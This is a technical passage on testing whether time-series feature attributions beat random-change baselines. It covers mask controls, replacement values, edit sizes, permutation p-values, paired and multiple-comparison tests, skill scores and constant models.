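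If all four masks mark the same brief stretch, covering a fraction $\rho$ of the recording, the probability that a given moment falls under all four shifted masks is $\rho^4$. Dividing by the original share $\rho$ gives a ratio of $\rho^3$, which is 0.001 for a stretch that takes up a tenth of the recording. If the masks mark a frequency throughout the recording, shifting changes nothing and the ratio is 1. Madabushi and colleagues want this result because such a mask in a barn recording probably reflects ventilation noise. When they added high-frequency noise to the recordings of unhealthy birds, the ratio stayed near 1 for 81 of 121 unhealthy recordings and 19 of 139 healthy ones.

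*AGRI-Fidelity* uses shifted masks to test agreement *between models*. Madabushi and colleagues separately measure how much a model's confidence falls after masking, but without a shifted control. To use shifted masks in the change test, a tester would shift one attribution along its own series, alter the points where the high scores land and run the model again. Madabushi and colleagues list as a limitation that a brief artefact, such as a click from a sensor, can pass as reliable. In the change test, the click should pass if the model really uses it. But constant masks become a problem, because every shifted copy marks the same points. If a classifier relies on a hum throughout the recording, an attribution that correctly marks all of it can only tie with its shifted copies.

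A shifted copy can also be a poor control when the recording repeats itself. In an ECG with ten beats and marks on every QRS spike, a shift of one full beat puts nearly all the marks back on QRS spikes. The shifted copy is then also a good explanation, and altering its points may do as much damage as altering the original ones. The tester can exclude shifts close to a whole number of beats, but should report doing so because it deliberately weakens the control.

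Using the attribution of another series as the control is a stricter test than using the other controls. Datasets often contain single heartbeats aligned so that the QRS spike always falls in the middle. An attribution method that always marked the middle would easily beat random blocks and shifted copies, even if it ignored the model. Research on images and video has simple controls for such biases. *READ* (2026), on video attribution, includes a control that always favours the centre of the picture. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) compares methods with uniformly random scores, but notes that an edge detector, which responds to the input and ignores the model, could be used instead. The equivalent for a heartbeat would be to mark the steepest points.

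A borrowed attribution controls for position without requiring the tester to guess which positions the method tends to favor. The tester should alter the same number of top-scored points as before, because a threshold may select a different number in the other series. A correct attribution can still tie with borrowed ones. If the model classifies every aligned heartbeat by its QRS spike, correct attributions will be much the same for all of them, and swapping two will make little difference. If an attribution does better than its shifted copies but no better than borrowed ones, it marks a part of the heartbeat that matters to the model, but the test hasn't shown that anything in it is specific to the individual recording.

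## Choosing the value written into the changed points

After choosing which points to change, a tester has to replace their values, because most models accept neither gaps nor series of varying length (Mujkanovic, Doskoč and colleagues, 2020, *timeXplain*). An ideal replacement value would remove the information at a point without adding any. No known value does this for every model, and the choice can determine whether an attribution passes the test.

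### Why no value is neutral

Zero is the most common choice. In a raw ECG, a run of zeros is a flat line, which a classifier may have learned to associate with a loose electrode or a stopped heart. In the data behind *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?*, missing days count as zero sales, so zeros are common and the forecaster treats them as ordinary information. Zeros also create jumps wherever the neighbouring values are far from zero. Schlegel and colleagues warned in 2020 that zeroing a point often produces biased data that can itself help a model classify.

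Many datasets contain standardised series, rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Zero is then the series' mean, but the series may seldom take that value. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, planted known features in artificial noise and standardised the results. In one kind of series, the feature raises 60 of 150 points by 2. After standardisation, the background centres on about −0.57 and the feature on about 0.86, so zero is typical of neither. They also tried noise with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, intended to match the background, but standardisation had shifted the background and reduced its standard deviation to about 0.71.

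Filling the changed points with random noise avoids flat stretches but makes the series rougher. Suppose neighbouring values in a standardised series have a correlation of 0.98. The typical step from one point to the next is then $\sqrt{2(1-0.98)} = 0.2$, while the typical step between two independent, unit-variance noise values is $\sqrt{2} = 1.4$, seven times as large. These larger steps add high frequencies, and a model that relies on frequencies may react to them wherever they occur.

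*Do Time-Series QA Systems Read the Time Series?* (2026) edits whole series to find out whether question-answering systems use them. Its edits show what each kind of replacement keeps:

| Replacement | Keeps | Loses or adds |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | length | loses level and variation |
| The series' mean | level | loses variation |
| Noise with the series' mean and spread | approximate level and spread | loses order, adds high frequencies |
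| The series' own values, shuffled | the exact set of values | loses order |
| Values from another series | a realistic shape | may add evidence for another class |

If the changed points take their values from another series, the result depends on which series is used as the donor. Mujkanovic and colleagues point out that a randomly drawn donor may be atypical, or so similar to the original that almost nothing changes. They therefore average over several donors, using ten in their experiments.

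### Altered series unlike the training data

A model's output is hard to interpret when the input is very different from its training data, which is known as the out-of-distribution problem. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) argues for replacement values that keep the input similar to the training data. Otherwise, the output may depend on accidents such as the model's random initial weights. According to *Feature Perturbation Augmentation for Reliable Evaluation of Importance Estimators in Neural Networks* (2023), accuracy can fall considerably even when a tester masks only unimportant pixels.

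One remedy is to use realistic replacement values. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) fills in missing pixels with a linear estimate plus noise. A network trained to spot the altered pixels did much worse on these images than on images where every altered pixel had the same fixed value.

But a replacement can be too realistic. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, describe an image classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. (The "baseline" in their title is the replacement value, not a random-change baseline.) If an attribution correctly marks the snow and a generative model fills in that region, it adds more snow, and the prediction stays the same. Similarly, a good generator given a heartbeat without its QRS spike might well add a new spike.

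Another remedy is to train the model on altered inputs, as *Feature Perturbation Augmentation* does. *A Systematic Benchmark of Explainable Methods for Temporal Attribution in Sequential Recommendation* (2026) trains two versions of each recommender, one to explain and a second, trained on masked inputs, to use in the test. The test inputs then resemble the second version's training data, but a drop in its performance shows only what that version relies on, and the first may rely on different evidence. Training a single model on altered inputs avoids this mismatch, but doesn't help someone who wants to explain a classifier already in use.

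### The same replacement can make unequal edits

The random-change baseline is meant to account for these side effects, since the random points receive the same kind of replacement. This works only if replacing the random points causes side effects about as large as replacing the points the explanation selected, and it may not.

The size of an edit is the Euclidean distance between the original series $x$ and the altered series $x'$:

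$$\lVert x' - x \rVert = \sqrt{\sum_i (x'_i - x_i)^2}$$

Suppose an attribution marks ten points on the peaks of a standardised series, all with values near 2. Setting them to zero changes each by about 2, so the edit has a length of about $\sqrt{10 \times 4} \approx 6.3$. Values in a standardised series have a mean square of 1, so zeroing ten random points gives a typical length of $\sqrt{10 \times 1} \approx 3.2$. The explanation-guided edit is about twice as long, even though both edits set ten points to zero.

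Other replacements give different ratios. These are typical lengths for the same series, assuming that its maximum is 3:

| Replacement | Ten peaks near 2 | Ten random points |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 6.3 | 3.2 |
| Noise (mean 0, standard deviation 1) | 7.1 | 4.5 |
| Sign flipped | 12.6 | 6.3 |
| Maximum minus the value | 3.2 | 11.4 |
| Original value plus noise (standard deviation 1) | 3.2 | 3.2 |

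A model could change its prediction whenever the Euclidean length of an edit exceeds 5, wherever the edited points are. Zeroing the ten tallest points would then change every prediction. If the values follow a standard normal distribution, zeroing ten random points would change only about one prediction in 200. An attribution that marks the tallest points could therefore beat the random-change baseline even if it contains no information about the model.

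Some attribution methods favour points far from zero. With an all-zero reference, Integrated Gradients multiplies an average derivative by the point's value, so these points tend to get larger scores, and zeroing changes them most. Inversion, which subtracts each value from the maximum, has the opposite bias. If the attributions in the 2019 test on the CNN favoured peaks, inversion changed the random points more, which may help explain why it lowered accuracy by 0.45 in both arms.

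### Should the edits be the same size?

A tester could match the lengths of the two edits by zeroing 40 random points instead of ten, but then the numbers of points would differ. Drawing the random points only from those with values near 2 or −2 keeps both the lengths and the numbers of points equal. However, if the values follow a bell curve, a series of 500 points has only about 23 values above 2 or below −2. Ten points drawn from these would include about four of the marked ones, so the two arms would partly test the same points. Adding noise to the original values instead of zeroing them makes the edits equal automatically, but a peak at 2 usually remains a peak, so much of the information survives.

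Another objection to matching at all is that the model may use the size of a value. Suppose an alarm classifies engine vibrations by their energy, the sum of the squared values. Zeroing a set of points removes energy equal to the square of the edit's Euclidean length. An attribution that marks the largest vibrations is correct, but it could only tie with a random change of the same length, because matching removes the difference in energy that the attribution identified.

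It therefore makes sense to run the comparison both with and without matching the size of the edits. An attribution that beats a size-matched control has identified something beyond the places where large edits are possible. One that beats random points only without matching may still be right, but the result doesn't show whether the model uses the large values or is merely disrupted by large edits. A ranking by distance from the replacement value, computed without the model, would be a useful extra control. If changing its top-ranked points harms the model's performance as much as changing the attribution's, the attribution's advantage over random points is weak evidence that it is right.

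### Why the ranking of methods depends on the replacement

Picard and colleagues show that the replacement value can determine which attribution method is best, even for a linear model, $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$. They score methods by deletion, in which a tester replaces the top-ranked inputs one after another and adds up the model's outputs along the way, with a lower total being better.

In a linear model, setting input $i$ to zero removes $w_i x_i$ from the output, so the best order starts with the largest product $w_i x_i$. Integrated Gradients and Occlusion both rank inputs by this product when they use zero as the reference or fill-in value, so no other method can beat them. Adding random noise between 0 and 1 instead changes the output by $w_i/2$ on average, whatever the value of $x_i$, so the best order then depends only on the weights.

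The paper concludes that Saliency and SmoothGrad, whose scores equal the weights in this model, are optimal under added noise. This conclusion has the wrong sign because adding a positive amount to an input with a positive weight raises the output. Changing the inputs with the largest weights first therefore gives the worst total. The conclusion would hold for noise between −1 and 0.

The broader argument still holds after this correction, as a series of two points shows. Suppose the values are 4 and 1, the weights are 1 and 3, and $b = 0$, so the output is 7. Zeroing the first point lowers the output to 3, and zeroing the second lowers it to 4. Integrated Gradients scores better on this test because it ranks the first point higher. If each point is instead lowered by 0.5, the output falls to 6.5 for the first point and 5.5 for the second, and Saliency scores better because it ranks the second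 point higher. Both methods describe the model correctly, but Integrated Gradients measures what a point contributes compared with zero, while Saliency measures how sensitive the output is to a small change in that point. The choice of replacement value favours one of these measures over the other.

The paper's experiments use image classifiers, 11 replacement values and more than 20,000 explanations. On a ResNet50, the ranking of attribution methods under deletion changed greatly with the replacement value. The ranking was much more stable under insertion, the reverse test, which starts from replacement values alone. But about 80% of the insertion score came from images far outside the network's usual range, so the stable ranking may mostly reflect how the network handles unusual inputs.

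Picard and colleagues also used the drop in the network's class scores to measure how much information each replacement removed, and the distance to the nearest training example in the network's internal representation to measure how unfamiliar the resulting images were. Replacements that removed more information also produced less familiar images. For many replacements, the network confidently assigned a class even to an image containing nothing else. They propose generating an image that sets the activity of the network's second-to-last layer to zero. This gave a better trade-off between removing information and keeping images familiar, but the generated image differs from one network to another, and they did not test the idea on time series.

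Combining deletion and insertion scores doesn't stop the results from depending on the replacement value either. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) subtracts the deletion score from the insertion score, and it uses two kinds of replacement because such scores are sensitive to which one is used. Picard and colleagues found that rankings based on the same difference changed with the replacement value.

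### Sixteen replacements on time series

Schlegel and Keim's 2023 comparison shows a similar dependence in time series. Its 16 strategies replace single points or stretches with zeros, means, inverted values, the dataset's extremes, random values, or values above or below the normal range. Zero and the "local mean" gave identical results throughout, as expected if that mean was the average of a standardised series. This effectively leaves 14 strategies.

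These are the percentages of predictions that flipped to another class on the three datasets, for four of the seven attribution methods and some of the strategies:

| Dataset | Replacement | Saliency | DeepLIFT | Occlusion | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FordA | Zero, points | 48 | 48 | 56 | 48 |
| FordA | Below range, stretches | 58 | 50 | 46 | 57 |
| FordB | Zero, stretches | 94 | 70 | 43 | 95 |
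| FordB | Above range, stretches | 52 | 28 | 13 | 53 |
| ElectricDevices | Zero, points | 81 | 98 | 59 | 89 |
| ElectricDevices | Below range, points | 93 | 89 | 63 | 88 |

On FordA, Occlusion ranks first when single points are replaced with zeros but last when stretches are replaced with low values. On ElectricDevices, Saliency ranks sixth of the seven methods with zeros and first with values below the normal range. A study that used only one replacement could therefore have recommended either method. The highest share of flipped predictions on FordA, 58%, came from values outside the normal range, and many of those predictions flipped only after a large part of the series had changed. Schlegel and Keim compare this to an adversarial attack, an input designed to fool a model, and doubt that it shows much about how the model normally makes predictions.

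They also recorded the Euclidean distance between each original and altered series, and the cosine distance, which compares their shapes and ignores overall scale. They suggest that a method is more focused if it flips predictions with small distances and few altered points. In the example of the ten peaks, either distance would have shown that the edits were unequal. If the series has 100 points, the cosine distance is about 0.23 for the explanation-guided change and 0.05 for the random one. However, the study had no random change to compare its distances with.

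The replacement value can change whether an attribution method appears to rank points correctly. In their study of class-dependent effects, Baer and colleagues used the degradation score, which is positive if altering the most important points first does more damage than altering the least important first. For Occlusion on Wafer, a set of sensor recordings from chip manufacturing, the score for one network was 0.278 when the points were replaced with zeros and −0.204 when they were replaced with Gaussian noise. Occlusion's ranking therefore appears useful in the first test and backwards in the second.

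### What to do in practice

Both arms of a comparison should receive the same replacement. If it is random, the tester should repeat the draw several times in each arm so that the result doesn't depend on one lucky set of noise values. It also helps to run the model on a series made entirely of the replacement value before the test. A confident prediction suggests that the value carries evidence for a class, but an uncertain one doesn't guarantee that the value is harmless when mixed with real data.

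The tester should use several replacements with different side effects, such as zero, noise and values from other series, and compare each with its own random-change baseline. Using several replacements is already common when ranking attribution methods. *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* uses four replacement distributions, and *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) reports AOPC under three schemes. Schlegel and Keim recommend combining the results of several strategies, but an average can hide disagreement between them. The two Wafer scores average 0.037, which suggests that the attribution contains almost no information, when in fact the two replacements give conflicting results. Separate results are more informative, provided the tester chooses the replacements in advance and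 reports all of them.

The typical edit size in each arm belongs next to the accuracies. Accuracy drops of 0.34 in one arm and 0.06 in the other are stronger evidence when the edit sizes are 3.3 and 3.2 than when they are 6.3 and 3.2. In the second case, readers also need the result of a size-matched control.

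## From one random comparison to a significance test

In the running example, changing the ten top-scored points in each series left the model with an accuracy of 0.60, and changing ten random points left it at 0.88. An attribution has to bring accuracy below 0.88 to beat chance, but that figure comes from a single draw, and ten other random points per series might have given 0.87 or 0.90. A tester has to repeat the random change many times to find out how often chance alone would produce an accuracy as low as 0.60.

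### Building the null distribution

The null hypothesis is that the points an attribution scores highest matter no more to the model than points chosen at random. The test has four steps:

1. Make the explanation-guided change to the whole test set and record the quality metric.
2. Choose new random points in every series, matching the attribution's number and grouping, alter them in the same way and record the metric for the whole test set.
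3. Repeat step 2 until there are $B$ random results. Together they form the null distribution.
4. Count the random results that are at least as damaging as the explanation-guided one, and compute the p-value:

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of draws at least as damaging}}{B + 1}$$

Suppose the test set has 1,000 series and the tester makes 99 draws, which give accuracies between 0.86 and 0.90. None is as low as the explanation-guided accuracy of 0.60, so $p = (1 + 0)/(99 + 1) = 0.01$. If the explanation-guided accuracy had been 0.87 and 17 of the draws had been as low or lower, $p$ would have been 0.18, and chance could plausibly have explained the result.

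The 1 in the formula counts the explanation-guided result itself. If the null hypothesis is true, that result is another random draw, so each of the $B + 1$ results has the same chance of being the most damaging. With 99 random draws, a worthless attribution would therefore come first about once in 100 tests. Leaving out the 1 would give $p = 0$ in that case, which wrongly implies that it could never happen.

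For the same reason, $p$ can't be smaller than $1/(B + 1)$, however large the gap. With 99 draws between 0.86 and 0.90, explanation-guided accuracies of 0.60 and 0.85 both give 0.01. More draws lower this limit and make the p-value itself more precise:

| Random draws | Smallest possible p | Typical error when the true p is 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 99 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 999 | 0.001 | 0.007 |

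The attribution has to beat all 19 draws to reach the usual 5% level when the test uses only 19. With 99 draws, a borderline result could easily fall on the other side of that level if the tester repeated the whole test. Extra draws take fairly little computation because the attributions stay the same, but 99 draws in the example still require 99,000 runs of the model. A tester who can't do that many may use the reversed ranking as a reference that needs fewer runs, but a single reference gives no null distribution.

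The size of the test set also matters. At an accuracy of 0.88, the standard deviation between random draws is at most about 0.01 with 1,000 series, but it can reach 0.046 with 50. A gap of 0.05 would therefore be strong evidence with 1,000 series but could easily arise by chance with 50.

However, more draws do not make an unfair control fair. The worthless attribution from the earlier example, which marked a random block in each series, would get a $p$ of 0.01 against 99 draws of scattered points and 0.001 against 999. The low p-value would be correct in a narrow sense, since the attribution's points do behave differently from scattered points, but the reason has nothing to do with the model.

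### One series or many

The p-value of 0.01 in the running example applies to the 1,000 series as a group. A gap of 0.28 means 280 extra errors, so the attributions could be excellent for 280 series and useless for the other 720.

To test the attribution for one series, the tester picks random points to change in that series alone. The metric should be the predicted probability of the class rather than accuracy, because a single prediction is either right or wrong. Suppose the explanation-guided change lowers this probability from 0.97 to 0.40 for one heartbeat, and three of 99 random changes lower it at least as far. Then $p = (1 + 3)/100 = 0.04$. This is evidence about that heartbeat if the tester chose it before seeing the results. Among 1,000 heartbeats with worthless attributions, about 50 would have a $p$ of 0.05 or less, and the tester could easily pick one of them as an illustration.

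People who choose an attribution method usually want to know whether it beats random changes on average, including on series outside the test set. A paired test addresses this. For each series, the tester subtracts the effect of the random change from the effect of the explanation-guided change, which gives one gap per series. If the $n$ gaps have mean $\bar g$ and standard deviation $s$, the test statistic is

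$$t = \frac{\bar g}{s/\sqrt{n}}$$

The null hypothesis is now that the average gap over all such series is zero. A large $t$ means the observed average gap is many times its standard error. Almost any change to some series disrupts the model's output, while changes to others barely affect it. Pairing helps because subtracting within each series removes much of this difference.

A single random draw per series can be enough for a significance test, because the comparison is repeated across series. Averaging several draws per series is better because it reduces the noise in each gap.

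*How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* applies this test to the gaps between attribution order and random order across its 30 series, for both deletion (masking positions) and insertion (restoring them).

| Test | Mean gap | Standard deviation across series | t | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.217 | 0.24 | 4.95 | 0.00003 |
| Insertion | 0.271 | 0.44 | 3.29 | 0.003 |

Neither result is likely to be due to luck in the choice of series. The insertion gap is larger on average but less significant, because it varies more from series to series. These figures give a 95% confidence interval for the average gap of about 0.13 to 0.31 for deletion and about 0.10 to 0.44 for insertion. Assuming a bell curve as before, random order would recover the forecast faster than the explanation's order in more than one series in four.

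The attributions in this test come from SHAP, which compares each input with a random sample of background data, so the study repeated the evaluation with five different background samples. The deletion gap stayed between 0.216 and 0.263, with $p$ below 0.001 every time, and the insertion gap stayed between 0.269 and 0.284, with $p$ below 0.01 every time. The conclusion should extend to the panel's other series, because the 30 series tested are a random sample from the panel. It may not hold for another model, or for the same model after retraining, because all the forecasts came from one trained network.

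A $t$-test can mislead when there are few series and some of them have very large gaps. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, a common alternative, ranks the gaps by absolute size and compares the ranks of the positive and negative ones, so no single gap can dominate the result.

A very small p-value can rule out luck as the explanation for a difference, but not other explanations. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) used the Wilcoxon test on 100 sentences processed by the language model GPT-2 Small. They measured how well SHAP scores ranked the model's internal features by the effect of switching each one off. For all 100 sentences, scores computed for the individual sentence ranked the features better than scores averaged over many sentences ($p$ of about $4 \times 10^{-18}$). But many features with high average scores were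 inactive in a given sentence, and switching off an inactive feature does nothing. When Xie and Al-Moubayed compared only active features, the advantage disappeared. In the change test, edits of unequal size could produce a p-value just as small.

### Many comparisons at once

The 2019 table by Schlegel and colleagues has 60 results to compare with a random change, one for each combination of five attribution methods, three types of model and four kinds of change. If no method carried any information and each comparison were tested separately at the 5% level, about three of the 60 would still be significant. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 95%.

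Hämäläinen and Webb (2017), in *A Tutorial on Statistically Sound Pattern Discovery*, call such results false discoveries, meaning patterns that appear in a sample but not in the population it came from. In their extreme example, the top 197,183,686 rules from a standard search for positive associations in a forest cover dataset all described negative associations.

In the 2019 table, accuracy falls more under the attribution-guided change than under the random change in 41 of the 60 cells, equally in three and less in 16. If the attributions were worthless, one would expect about as many larger falls as smaller ones, so the excess is encouraging. But the table has only 12 random figures, each used as the control for five attribution methods. If one random change did unusually little damage, all five methods would look good together. The expected number of false positives is still three,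 but they would tend to occur in clusters, so a simple count of 41 against 16 overstates the evidence. Calculating which of the 41 would pass a significance test requires repeated random draws.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% level by the number of tests. For 60 tests, each $p$ must be at most $0.05/60$, or about 0.0008. With 99 draws the smallest possible $p$ is 0.01, so even a perfect attribution would fail. The tester needs at least 1,199 draws per comparison before any result can pass.

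A less strict remedy, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, limits the expected share of false positives among the results that pass. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that satisfies

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m} \times 0.05$$

where $k$ is its place in the order and $m$ is the number of tests, and accepts that result and all those before it. With 60 tests and 99 draws each, a $p$ of 0.01 passes only if at least 12 comparisons reach it.

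Xie and Al-Moubayed used this procedure when they compared attribution scores with the measured effects of changing GPT-2's features. After correction, four of eight tests remained significant for scores that explained a linear classifier, and two of seven for scores that explained a small neural network. For the network, a method that multiplies each feature's gradient by its value narrowly missed significance, with a corrected $p$ of 0.08. Its uncorrected $p$ of about 0.03 would have been significant if it had been the only test. The four significant tests for the linear classifier represent only two distinct results, because three of the methods are mathematically identical on a linear model.

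Correcting for multiple tests makes the significance level stricter, so a real effect is easier to miss. A tester can reduce the number of tests to correct for by naming one main comparison in advance, with a fixed replacement value and a fixed share of points to alter, and treating the others as exploratory. Trying six replacement values and reporting the one with the lowest $p$ counts as six tests, even if the paper omits the other five.

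### How large is the advantage?

A p-value depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the effect. Suppose an explanation-guided change causes errors in only 0.5 percentage points more of the series than a random change does, and the per-series differences have a standard deviation of 0.4. With 1,000 series, $t$ is about 0.4, which is not significant. With 100,000 series, it is about 4, which is highly significant, although the advantage is just as small. The size of the advantage therefore needs its own measure, and several studies have proposed measures that assign random changes a score of zero.

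The most direct measure is a difference between two areas. Hahn, Königsfeld and colleagues (2026), in *EXCODER*, alter more and more of each series and track the F1 score, which combines how many of a class's members the model finds with how many of its predictions for that class are right. They compute the area under this curve for changes at random positions and subtract the area for changes in attribution order:

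$$\text{AUC}_{\text{XAI-RND}} = \text{AUC}_{\text{RND}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{XAI}}$$

A score of zero means the attribution did as well as random selection, and a positive score means it found positions that were more damaging than random ones. On heartbeat data, Integrated Gradients scored 0.21 for a simple neural network whose random area was 0.43, so following the attribution roughly halved the area.

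However, raw differences are hard to compare between models because a difference can't exceed the random area. Hahn and colleagues also tested a linear model on the heartbeats, and its random area was only 0.25. The best attribution for that model came from RISE, which scores positions by the model's average output over many randomly masked inputs. Its difference of 0.12 looks much worse than 0.21, but RISE also removed about half of the random area.

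A skill score makes this adjustment explicitly. Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023), in *Finding the right XAI method*, borrow it from weather forecasting, where it measures how far a forecast improves on a simple reference. If $q_m$ is the result for an attribution method, $q_r$ the result for random scores and $q^*$ the best possible result, then

$$S = \frac{q_m - q_r}{q^* - q_r}$$

Random scores get 0 and a perfect attribution gets 1. A negative value means that the method did worse than random.

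The score depends on what counts as perfect. In the running example, $q_r$ is 0.88 and $q_m$ is 0.60. If a perfect attribution would reduce accuracy to zero, the skill is 0.32. If it would reduce accuracy only to 0.5, the accuracy of guessing between two equally common classes, the skill is 0.74. Either choice is defensible, but readers need to know which one the tester made.

Bommer and colleagues applied the score to networks that infer the decade from a map of simulated temperatures. In one test, they replaced up to half of each map, starting with the top-scored pixels, and counted how many predictions stayed the same. Every attribution method had positive skill. In another, they altered random sets of 40 pixels and correlated the change in output with the sum of those pixels' scores, and several gradient methods had negative skill. Bommer and colleagues' explanation is that gradients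 describe small changes, while this test replaces pixels outright. An attribution can therefore score below random and still be right about what it was designed to measure.

AMEE, the evaluation framework of Nguyen and colleagues, produces a score from 0 to 1 that is easy to mistake for a skill score. It alters the test series in four ways and measures the accuracy of up to five "referee" classifiers, which need not include the model that the attribution explains. For each combination of alteration and referee, it rescales the areas under the accuracy curves so that the best and worst methods in the comparison fall at opposite ends of the scale. It then averages the results and rescales again. A score of 0 therefore means the worst method tested, which may not be the random one.

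On ten artificial datasets, the random explanation came last every time, with a score of 0.00, but on 15 real datasets it averaged 0.37. On GunPoint, a set of recordings of people drawing a gun or pointing a finger, it scored 0.81 and beat four of the eight attribution methods. One of the four was GradientSHAP, a gradient-based version of SHAP, which scored 0.74. If the scores are rescaled so that random is 0 and the best method stays at 1, GradientSHAP gets $(0.74 - 0.81)/(1 - 0.81)$, or about −0.37.

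Rescaling also hides the size of the differences. If every method in a comparison had almost the same area, the best would still score 1 and the worst 0. AMEE can help someone choose between methods, but they also need the raw areas to see whether the choice matters.

### Reading the ± figures

Tables of such scores often include a ± figure, whose meaning depends on what varied. In the sales study, the standard deviation describes differences between series. Bommer and colleagues' error bars show standard errors, which describe the uncertainty of an average. For an average over 50 maps, the standard error is about a seventh of the standard deviation, so the same data can look tightly clustered or widely spread depending on which is reported.

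Pandey, Mohapatra and colleagues (2026), in *TimeSliver*, compare their own method with 12 others and a random ranking. Their table gives standard deviations, from experiments on three different splits of each dataset into training and test data. These are some of the results for brain recordings (EEG) that the models sort into five stages of sleep:

| Ranking | Score when keeping up to 20% of points |
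|---|---|
| Random | 9.33 ± 0.38 |
| Attention Tracing | 9.28 ± 0.30 |
| Grad-SAM | 9.38 ± 0.34 |
| Integrated Gradients | 14.24 ± 0.29 |
| TimeSliver | 14.52 ± 0.15 |

The score is the area under an accuracy curve. Pandey and colleagues keep the top-ranked points and set the others to zero, so a higher score is better. They also retrain the models on what remains, so the score measures how useful the points are to new models rather than how much the original model relies on them. Dividing the score by 0.2 gives the average accuracy, which is about 47% for random points and 71% for those chosen by Integrated Gradients.

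Attention Tracing and Grad-SAM, which both use a Transformer's attention weights, are within 0.05 of the random ranking. The spreads are several times larger than that, so the table gives no evidence that either method beats random here. Integrated Gradients is far above random on the EEG data but below it on recordings of animal sounds (8.34 ± 0.46 compared with 9.06 ± 0.02), so testing it on only one dataset would have been misleading.

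Two methods can differ even when the spreads of their scores overlap. Suppose random points score 8.9, 9.4 and 9.7 on three splits, and an attribution scores 9.1, 9.6 and 9.9. The spreads mostly overlap, but the attribution is ahead by 0.2 on every split. A paired test would detect this consistency if there were enough splits. With only three, a method no better than random would be ahead on all of them one time in eight, so a lead on every split is still weak evidence.

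Hahn and colleagues' ± values are standard deviations over five training runs of the same model, so they show whether a result holds after retraining. On vibration data from milling machines, one of their models gave a gap of 0.08 ± 0.03 with Saliency and −0.03 ± 0.05 with Integrated Gradients. The first looks like a modest advantage over random changes, and the second is indistinguishable from no advantage.

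For a Transformer on the same data, all five attribution methods scored 0.00 ± 0.00, possibly because the model always returned the same class rather than because every method failed. The random area was 0.49, and 96% of the recordings belong to one class. A model that always returned that class would have an average F1 score of 0.49 over the two classes, whichever points the tester altered.

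## Models that ignore their inputs, wholly or for one class

An input-ignoring model's output does not depend on its input, or on some part or aspect of it. The extreme case is a constant model, which gives the same output for every series. The milling-machine Transformer on which all five attribution methods scored 0.00 may have been nearly constant. No attribution can beat a random change on a constant model, but the same tie occurs with some models that do use their inputs, so a tester needs further checks to find the cause.

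### The test on a constant model

Suppose 90% of the heartbeats in a test set are normal, and a classifier labels every recording "normal" with a probability of 0.9. Its accuracy is 0.90. Setting ten random points in each recording to zero changes none of its outputs, and neither does setting the ten top-scored points to zero:

$$\text{qm}(\text{original}) = \text{qm}(\text{random change}) = \text{qm}(\text{explanation-guided change}) = 0.90$$

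The attribution fails because the result after the explanation-guided change has to be strictly lower than the result after the random one. Repeating the random change doesn't help, because all 99 draws tie with the explanation-guided change and so count as at least as damaging, which gives $p = (1 + 99)/100 = 1$.

The attribution may still be correct. No time point affects this model's output, so every point should score zero, and most standard methods would give that result. Saliency and Integrated Gradients return zeros because the derivatives are zero, and SHAP and Occlusion return zeros because revealing or covering a point doesn't change the output. But a rule that selects the top 5% of points picks 25 from a series of 500 even when all the scores are equal. The test then measures the effect of altering 25 points that all scored zero.

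An attribution that gave the QRS spike a high score would be wrong about this model, but it would get the same accuracy and p-value as the correct one. The failed test is therefore evidence against the model, but it doesn't show whether the explanation is right. The problem may even lie in the data. If the recordings contain no information about the diagnosis, no classifier can reliably do better than always choosing the majority class.

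### Does zero impact mean a flawed model?

In their 2020 plan, Schlegel and colleagues warn that a model can reach good accuracy on unbalanced data by learning only to predict the majority class, but argue that a working attribution should find relevant time points even then. They add that if a classifier predicts the same class for every input, every technique, including the random change, should have zero impact, and that this indicates a flawed model.

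These two claims are hard to reconcile, because if no alteration has any effect, there are no relevant points for an attribution to find. The first claim makes sense only for a model whose label is constant but whose probabilities vary. For example, a classifier might label every recording in the test set "normal" but give that label a probability between 0.55 and 0.99, depending on the width of the QRS spike. An attribution can correctly mark the spike, because the classifier uses it.

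Altering the spike might then push some probabilities below 0.5, so zero impact is no longer guaranteed. Suppose the alteration flips 20% of the predicted labels in each class. Overall accuracy drops 18 percentage points because of new errors on normal beats, but regains 2 from abnormal beats that the model previously got wrong, and ends at 0.74.

The second claim is a useful warning only when *every* technique has zero impact. In the 2019 results, altering DeepLIFT's top-ranked points had no effect on the recurrent networks, but altering Saliency's did, so not all of those networks gave constant outputs. Even when every technique has zero impact, the model may be sound and the test too weak to show an effect.

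### Checks that tell the cases apart

A tie can occur with or without a fall in performance. When inverting points lowered the CNN's accuracy by 0.45 in both arms, the model was clearly responding to its input. When neither arm shows a fall, there are at least four possible causes:

| Cause | Check | Result if this is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| The model is constant | Alter the whole input | Every output stays the same |
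| The model ignores order but uses the values | Shuffle the time points | Outputs stay the same, but change when the values do |
| The model has redundant evidence | Alter more points | Performance eventually falls |
| The metric is too coarse | Record probabilities | Probabilities fall while accuracy does not |

Recording probabilities is the easiest check, since most classifiers compute them anyway. Suppose the explanation-guided change lowers the probability of the correct class from 0.99 to 0.60 in every series, and the random change lowers it to 0.95. With two classes, neither change alters any predicted label, so accuracy is the same for both, although the attribution has clearly found points that matter. Also, if the series is the model's only input and the predicted probabilities vary from one unaltered series to another, the model is not constant.

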